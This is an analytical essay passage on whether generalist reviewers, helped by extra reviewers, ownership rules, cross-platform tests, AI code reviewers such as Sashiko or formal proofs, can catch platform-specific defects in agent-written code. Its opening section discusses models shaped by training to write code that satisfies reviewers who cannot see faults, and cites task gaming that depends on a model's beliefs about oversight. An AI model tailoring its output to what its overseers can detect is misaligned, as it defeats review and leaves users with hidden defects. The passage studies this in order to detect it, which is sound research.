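Training on reviewers' approvals is only one possible cause of a platform-specific defect in an agent's code. The model may never have learned how the platform behaves, or it may have failed to apply what it learned, as probably happened with Supabase's access rules. Training may also have favoured code that satisfies reviewers who can't see the fault. The diff could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better documentation may help if the model never learned the platform's behaviour, but if training rewarded faulty code, the reward needs to change.

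A model can adapt to its reviewers without intending to deceive them. In the invented example, training favours the neat patch whether or not the model has information about the platform. If the model lacks that information, training can leave it without it, because ratings from reviewers who never notice a fault contain no information about that fault.

Researchers could ask the model about the platform fact directly, then vary what they tell it about the reviewer. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Similarly, if a model included a Windows guard when it expected a specialist reviewer but not a generalist, ignorance couldn't explain the omission. Both prompts would have to mention Windows, since the word alone might remind the model to include the guard.

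To find out whether training on approvals caused the problem, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training. If the model never learned the platform, the defects that reviewers rarely notice should stay about as common. If the approvals shaped its code, those defects should become more common while the ones reviewers usually notice become rarer.

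## What could stand in for a specialist

A project that can't get a specialist to read every change can instead use more generalists, rules that send some changes to an expert, tests on each platform, AI reviewers, or mathematical proof. Premise 5 fails if any of these brings generalists up to the specialists' detection rate. No published experiment has measured this for platform-specific defects as a class, so the evidence is limited to how each aid works and what it has caught elsewhere. An aid that supplies a missing fact helps only if the generalist sees that the fact matters and acts on it.

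### More generalists

Suppose a generalist catches a certain defect with probability g, and so misses it with probability 1 − g. If n generalists review the change independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 − g multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore:

1 − (1 − g)^n

If each generalist has a 5% chance of catching the defect (g = 5%) and a specialist has a 60% chance, both invented numbers, then the chance that at least one of three generalists catches it is 14%. It would take 18 generalists to match the specialist.

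Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that reviewers miss defects independently of one another. Misses caused by carelessness may be nearly independent, since reviewers are careless at different moments. But people on the same team often lack the same knowledge. Suppose that nine in ten platform-specific defects depend on facts that nobody on the team knows, and that each reviewer catches the remaining one in ten half the time. A single reviewer still catches 5% on average, but extra reviewers soon add little, because the whole team can't catch more than 10%.

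| Generalists | Independent misses | Shared ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 18 | 60% | 10% |

The best-known argument for many reviewers is Eric Raymond's claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He means that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be understood quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. That works for a large open-source project whose readers use every kind of machine, but not for three colleagues who all write Linux server software and have never considered how a Mac treats file names. The number of reviewers made no significant difference in Chromium OS either.

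If a team can add a second reviewer, it should pick someone with a different background from the first. A colleague who uses a Mac might have caught the flaw in Git without being a better reviewer.

### Rules that send changes to experts

The simplest way to get a change to the right person is a code ownership rule. On GitHub, a project lists file patterns with the people or teams responsible for them, and it can make their approval a condition for merging. A made-up example:

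```
*.sql            @database-team
/src/windows/    @windows-team
```

The first line would have sent the unprotected Supabase table to the database team, provided the coding agent put the SQL in a separate file. OpenSSH's logging functions and Git's check for `.git` were in files that every platform used, so no rule about Windows or Linux folders would have matched them. Ownership rules work best for code that someone has already recognised as platform-specific.

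Rules could also depend on the content of a change. A rule requiring specialist review whenever a change deleted an `#ifdef` would have flagged the merge that introduced regreSSHion. It would also flag many harmless cleanups, and Git's original check contained nothing that such a rule could match.

Software can suggest reviewers too, usually people who have changed or reviewed the same files. Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues studied such a tool at JetBrains, which makes programming software, using records of more than 21,000 reviews (*Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*). Partway through, the company changed how the tool recommended reviewers. If people had been following the recommendations, their choices should have moved towards the new method's suggestions, but the researchers found no sign of this.

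They then surveyed developers at JetBrains and Microsoft. Of the 507 respondents at Microsoft, 92% said that in at least about 70% of cases they knew whom to pick as a reviewer before creating the review. Only 46% found the recommendations helpful more often than not. At JetBrains, where just 16 people answered, 25% did.

The survey's findings on how developers choose reviewers are more worrying. At Microsoft, 82–91% of respondents at least sometimes considered whether a person owned the files, had changed them before or was still involved with the code. Of 270 answers to an open question about what else they considered, 13 (5%) mentioned knowledge of a particular technology. One respondent, for example, would send SQL changes to someone good at SQL. The true share is probably higher, since the fixed list of options didn't include technical knowledge and people may not have thought to add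 it. But Kovalenko and colleagues describe a habit of looking for reviewers who are familiar with the file, and those reviewers may lack knowledge of the platform.

Over half of the 273 respondents said that choosing a reviewer is hardest in unusual contexts, such as code outside their own area, old code or a new team. Coding agents make it easier to change code in these contexts. Only 10 mentioned changes that need rare expertise, perhaps because such changes are rare or because developers seldom recognise them.

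Specialists' time is also limited. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, write that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one specialist gave up the role because of the volume of poor AI-written patches. If a rule sends specialists too many changes, they may review them as hastily as anyone else would.

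### Tests on each platform

A project can run its tests on every system it supports before a person reads the change. A generalist needs no platform knowledge to see that a test passed on Linux and failed on Windows. This catches most defects with obvious symptoms, including a wait function whose unit is seconds instead of milliseconds, and it would have exposed much of the broken code in OS-Bench. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three operating systems, two versions of each and two types of processor already make twelve.

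Tests miss most rare timing faults. The formula for several reviewers also applies to repeated tests. In Qualys's carefully prepared attack on OpenSSH's server, each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of interrupting the server at the right moment. At those odds, a test that lets 100 logins time out has a 1% chance of triggering the fault at least once. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 attempts, or ten hours at Qualys's pace.

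Someone who suspects the problem could write a test that deliberately sends the signal while the program is reserving memory, and the fault would then appear almost at once. But designing that test takes the same knowledge as spotting the defect in the diff.

Automatic checkers for data races (threads using the same memory without coordination) have a similar gap. They wouldn't report the ordering error in the example with the data and the flag, because its operations are atomic and C++ doesn't count those as a data race.

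Catching a defect that only an attacker would trigger requires a test that does what an attacker would do. A generalist can sometimes write one without knowing the relevant fact about the platform, by testing for the harm. For example, an application with private data obviously shouldn't let a stranger who isn't logged in read any table. A generalist who had never heard of row-level security could write a test for that, and the test would fail on an unprotected Supabase table.

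The same approach would have found part of Git's flaw. Git must prevent downloaded projects from writing to the real `.git` directory. The name has only eight spellings in upper and lower case, so a test program running on a Mac could quickly try them all. It would be far less likely to try `git~1`, or `.git` with a particular invisible character in the middle. Testing for harm is probably the most useful habit a generalist can adopt, but the test must include the input that causes the harm and run on the affected platform.

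### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer may know the platform fact that the person lacks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early attempt, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. It was trained partly on model-written code in which people had inserted bugs, along with their descriptions of those bugs. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, judges preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and found about as many real bugs. The test used short pieces of code, whereas AI reviewers now work on whole projects.

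The Linux kernel offers better evidence, since many of its reviewers are specialists and much of its code depends on how hardware behaves. In March 2026 Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, which reviews patches (proposed changes) sent to the kernel's mailing lists. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* compares it to a team of specialised reviewers who cover areas such as architecture, security, resource handling and concurrency. Sashiko uses instructions for individual parts of the kernel, from a collection that the developer Chris Mason started.

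Those instructions are a way to reuse specialists' knowledge. Gushchin explains in the announcement of Sashiko (2026) that only some parts of the kernel have good instructions. A short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code can help find bugs and avoid false alarms, and a specialist has to write it only once. Checklists added little for the human reviewers in the registration experiment, but a model that has read the platform's documentation may need only a reminder.

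Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. He identified them from notes in later fixes that name the faulty change. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. No reviewer could have found all of them, because some, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

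Human reviewers caught none of the bugs in this sample because of how Gushchin chose them. The test therefore doesn't show that Sashiko is better than a kernel specialist, who may have caught many other bugs that Sashiko would have missed. But it does suggest how much such a tool can add. If the generalist catches 5% of platform-specific defects, an AI reviewer flags 53% of the rest, and the generalist acts on every correct finding, together they catch 55%, close to the hypothetical specialist's 60%. Platform-specific defects may be harder for the tool than the average kernel bug, or easier where the platform is well documented. Either way, the test is the best evidence against premise 5.

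### The maintainers' dispute

The generalist in that calculation acts on every correct finding, which isn't easy when many are wrong. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raises too many minor points, and that false alarms are much harder to measure than missed bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management code, replied that Sashiko had got "quite a bit wrong" and produced much more noise than Mason's instructions did with Anthropic's Claude. Stoakes also planned to fix some bugs Sashiko had found in his patches.

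The next day, a discussion of an unrelated patch turned into an argument about the tool. According to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton, who leads memory management, wanted patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, and Stoakes and other maintainers objected. The process Morton outlined in the *mm/huge_memory* thread (2026) would have given authors a day to look at the AI review and perhaps revise their patch, followed by another day's wait. This cycle would have repeated as often as necessary before merging.

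*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, reports that Morton estimated that about 60% of reviews contain a real bug. Stoakes pointed out that this counts reviews, not comments. The Microsoft employee analysed 204 memory management reviews, which contained 466 findings, or about 2.3 each. If every finding had the same independent chance of being right, a chance of only about one in three would be enough for 60% of reviews to contain at least one real bug.

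The same analysis used simple text patterns to sort the findings by subject. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% how the new code interacts with existing code, and 9% older bugs nearby. The interaction findings matter most here because they depend on code outside the diff. The analysis didn't check whether the findings were correct.

The dispute continued in May, when Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained about false alarms and about the bot issuing the formal statement that kernel reviewers use to vouch for a patch. A generalist could easily mistake such a statement for a specialist's approval. However, a reply, *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), reports that the ext4 file system's developers accepted Sashiko's reviews after a trial in which only the patch authors and the maintainer received them. The developers judged the rate of false alarms low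 enough, but they are specialists who can quickly dismiss a wrong comment about their own file system.

### Comments people ignore, and silence

Zhong and colleagues found that developers on open-source projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Among suggestions that addressed a defect, the shares were 16.7% and 53.7%. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were wrong. Rejected suggestions can still be useful, since 24.0% of the sample led the developer to fix the problem another way.

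AI reviewers made 33,019 suggestions about defects and people made 616, so developers adopted more from AI reviewers in total, about 5,500 compared with 330. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers chose projects that used AI reviewers heavily, and people often describe a defect without proposing code. But it does show that a source of suggestions can prompt many repairs even if most of them go unused, provided that someone can pick out the right ones.

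An AI reviewer may also leave no comments. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub and leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub presents as a way to avoid noise. How much this should reassure a generalist depends on how often the AI reviewer catches platform-specific defects. Suppose 10% of changes contain one. If the AI reviewer catches half of these defects, a review with no comments lowers the chance of one to about 5%. If it catches only a tenth, the chance is still about 9%. GitHub doesn't publish a detection rate for such defects, so a generalist can't tell which estimate is closer.

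### Does the reviewer share the author's gaps?

When the same model writes and reviews code, the writer and reviewer may share gaps in knowledge, as colleagues on a team may. This arrangement is common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent was the first to review code written by an agent, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, give some idea of how much AI reviewers' misses overlap. They had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. Of these, 55 were plausible but wrong, and mostly passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work it does before answering. The models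 could read the whole project and run code, but couldn't search the web.

Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78%. They rejected few correct patches. Opus, for example, rejected 2 of 35 at every effort level.

Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Together they caught 34 (62%), but would have caught about 76% if their misses had been independent. Asking the same model again helped even less. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and never changed its verdict.

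The overlap may come from shared ignorance, but it could also arise because some patches are harder to judge or because all three models come from one company. A reviewer from another company might have different gaps, but this experiment didn't include one. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the stricter test may check something the original request didn't ask for. Accepting those patches could be reasonable.

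Familiarity with a platform may sometimes make a model a less careful reviewer. In reviews where Opus seemed to rely on remembering Django's official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have compared the patch with the remembered fix instead of checking it against the request. The remembered cases may also have been harder, which could explain some of the difference.

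Kernel developers have gone further than most. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they run leading models from several companies on each patch to weed out invented problems. With the two Claude reviewers, rejecting a patch when either one objects catches 34 of the wrong patches, while requiring both to object catches only 22, fewer than either model alone. A project that requires agreement to reduce false alarms may therefore lose the one correct comment about an obscure platform fact.

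Posch also reports that the kernel's maintainers decided to stop requiring a label on patches written with a model's help. Without a label, a project can't easily make sure that the model reviewing a patch is different from the one that helped write it.

### Concerns that don't change the verdict

The AI reviewers in the Django experiment often noticed more than their verdicts suggest. They accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews, and in 163 of these they described a specific concern about how the code worked. In 111, they named the very defect that made the patch wrong. (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, sorted the comments, and no person checked the sorting.)

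These reviewers may have decided that the behaviour was outside the request, which could easily happen with a platform-specific defect. An AI reviewer of Git's original check might have written that some file systems ignore case, then passed the change because the task was only to reject `.git`. A specialist who read the comment would know how serious the problem was, but a generalist who saw only the verdict would approve the change.

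Reading the models' review comments takes little effort and could help a lot. Across all the settings, the models reviewed wrong patches 495 times. They rejected the patch for the tested defect in 146 of those reviews (29%). Another 111 reviews named the defect but passed the patch, so 52% of the reviews identified it in total. It is still unclear whether the person reading the comments can tell which concerns matter.

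### Judging a warning

An experiment suggests that many developers can't tell which warnings from a static analysis tool are security threats. In *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009) asked industry developers to assess warnings from such a tool, which looks for likely errors without running the program, about code that contained real vulnerabilities. Average developers didn't correctly identify the threats, and only those with specific experience did better than chance. Experience with such tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled it.

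If the generalist acts on only half of the AI reviewer's correct findings, the two together catch 30% of platform-specific defects instead of the 55% calculated earlier. Generalists may judge findings better today because the tools of 2009 gave much terser warnings than a language model does, but a language model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong comment.

Being able to reproduce a defect helps a generalist more than reading an explanation of it. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 vulnerability reports that an Anthropic scanner produced for the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, in the fall of 2026. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and testing them turned up no false alarms in that batch. Someone else can also check findings before the generalist sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and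 Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Crashes are easy to demonstrate, but many platform-specific defects don't cause them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An unprotected Supabase table, for example, doesn't cause a crash, but an AI reviewer could demonstrate the defect by sending the attacker's request and showing other users' email addresses in the reply, which any generalist would understand. RegreSSHion would be much harder to demonstrate because the attack takes hours.

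After a correct warning, the reviewer must still judge the fix. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two leading models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. The models seldom succeeded completely, and often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added a fragile guard that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers recommend oversight by engineers who know the code's domain. The vulnerabilities were complex, so models may do better on simpler defects.

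Some defects leave a reviewer with hardly anything to judge. Supabase's own check, which took a specialist to write, lists tables that lack row-level security. A generalist can use it without a specialist's help, because the only remaining question is whether strangers are supposed to read those tables, which depends on the application. For this particular mistake, premise 5 is probably false wherever someone runs the check and reads the result.

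### What a proof assumes

Formal verification removes the need to judge a list of suspicions. A person or a model writes a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property on every input the proof covers, not just on the inputs someone tested, and a small, trusted program checks each step. A reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

For a long time, formal proofs were too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write such proofs, which should bring the cost down. A proof might show, for example, that single-threaded programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

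A proof applies to a mathematical model of the platform, and it holds for the real platform only where the model is accurate. For example, a simple model of the two threads that share the data and the flag might assume that the threads take turns, one operation at a time, and that the operations appear in the same order to every thread. Because the first thread writes the data before it sets the flag, the second thread always prints 42 under these assumptions. A proof of this would be valid, but the program could still print 0 on an ARM processor.

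A model of OpenSSH's single-threaded server would miss regreSSHion if it left out signals or assumed that `syslog()` never allocates memory. Researchers have accurate models of ARM's memory ordering, and a proof that used one would fail for the faulty version of the flag example, but somebody has to know that a simpler model isn't good enough.

A proof can also cover the wrong property. Git's original check rejected the exact name `.git`, and a proof of that would have been correct. The useful property was that no downloaded file could end up in the real `.git` directory, and proving it would have required a description of how each file system treats names.

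A generalist therefore still has to judge whether the proven property is the one that matters and whether the proof's assumptions fit the platform. This may be easier than reviewing a diff, because a careful proof has to state its assumptions. A generalist who reads "assumes that `syslog()` does not allocate memory" knows what to look up, but nothing in the code's call to `syslog()` shows that there is anything to check. Assumptions built into the model of the platform, such as threads taking turns, are easier to overlook.
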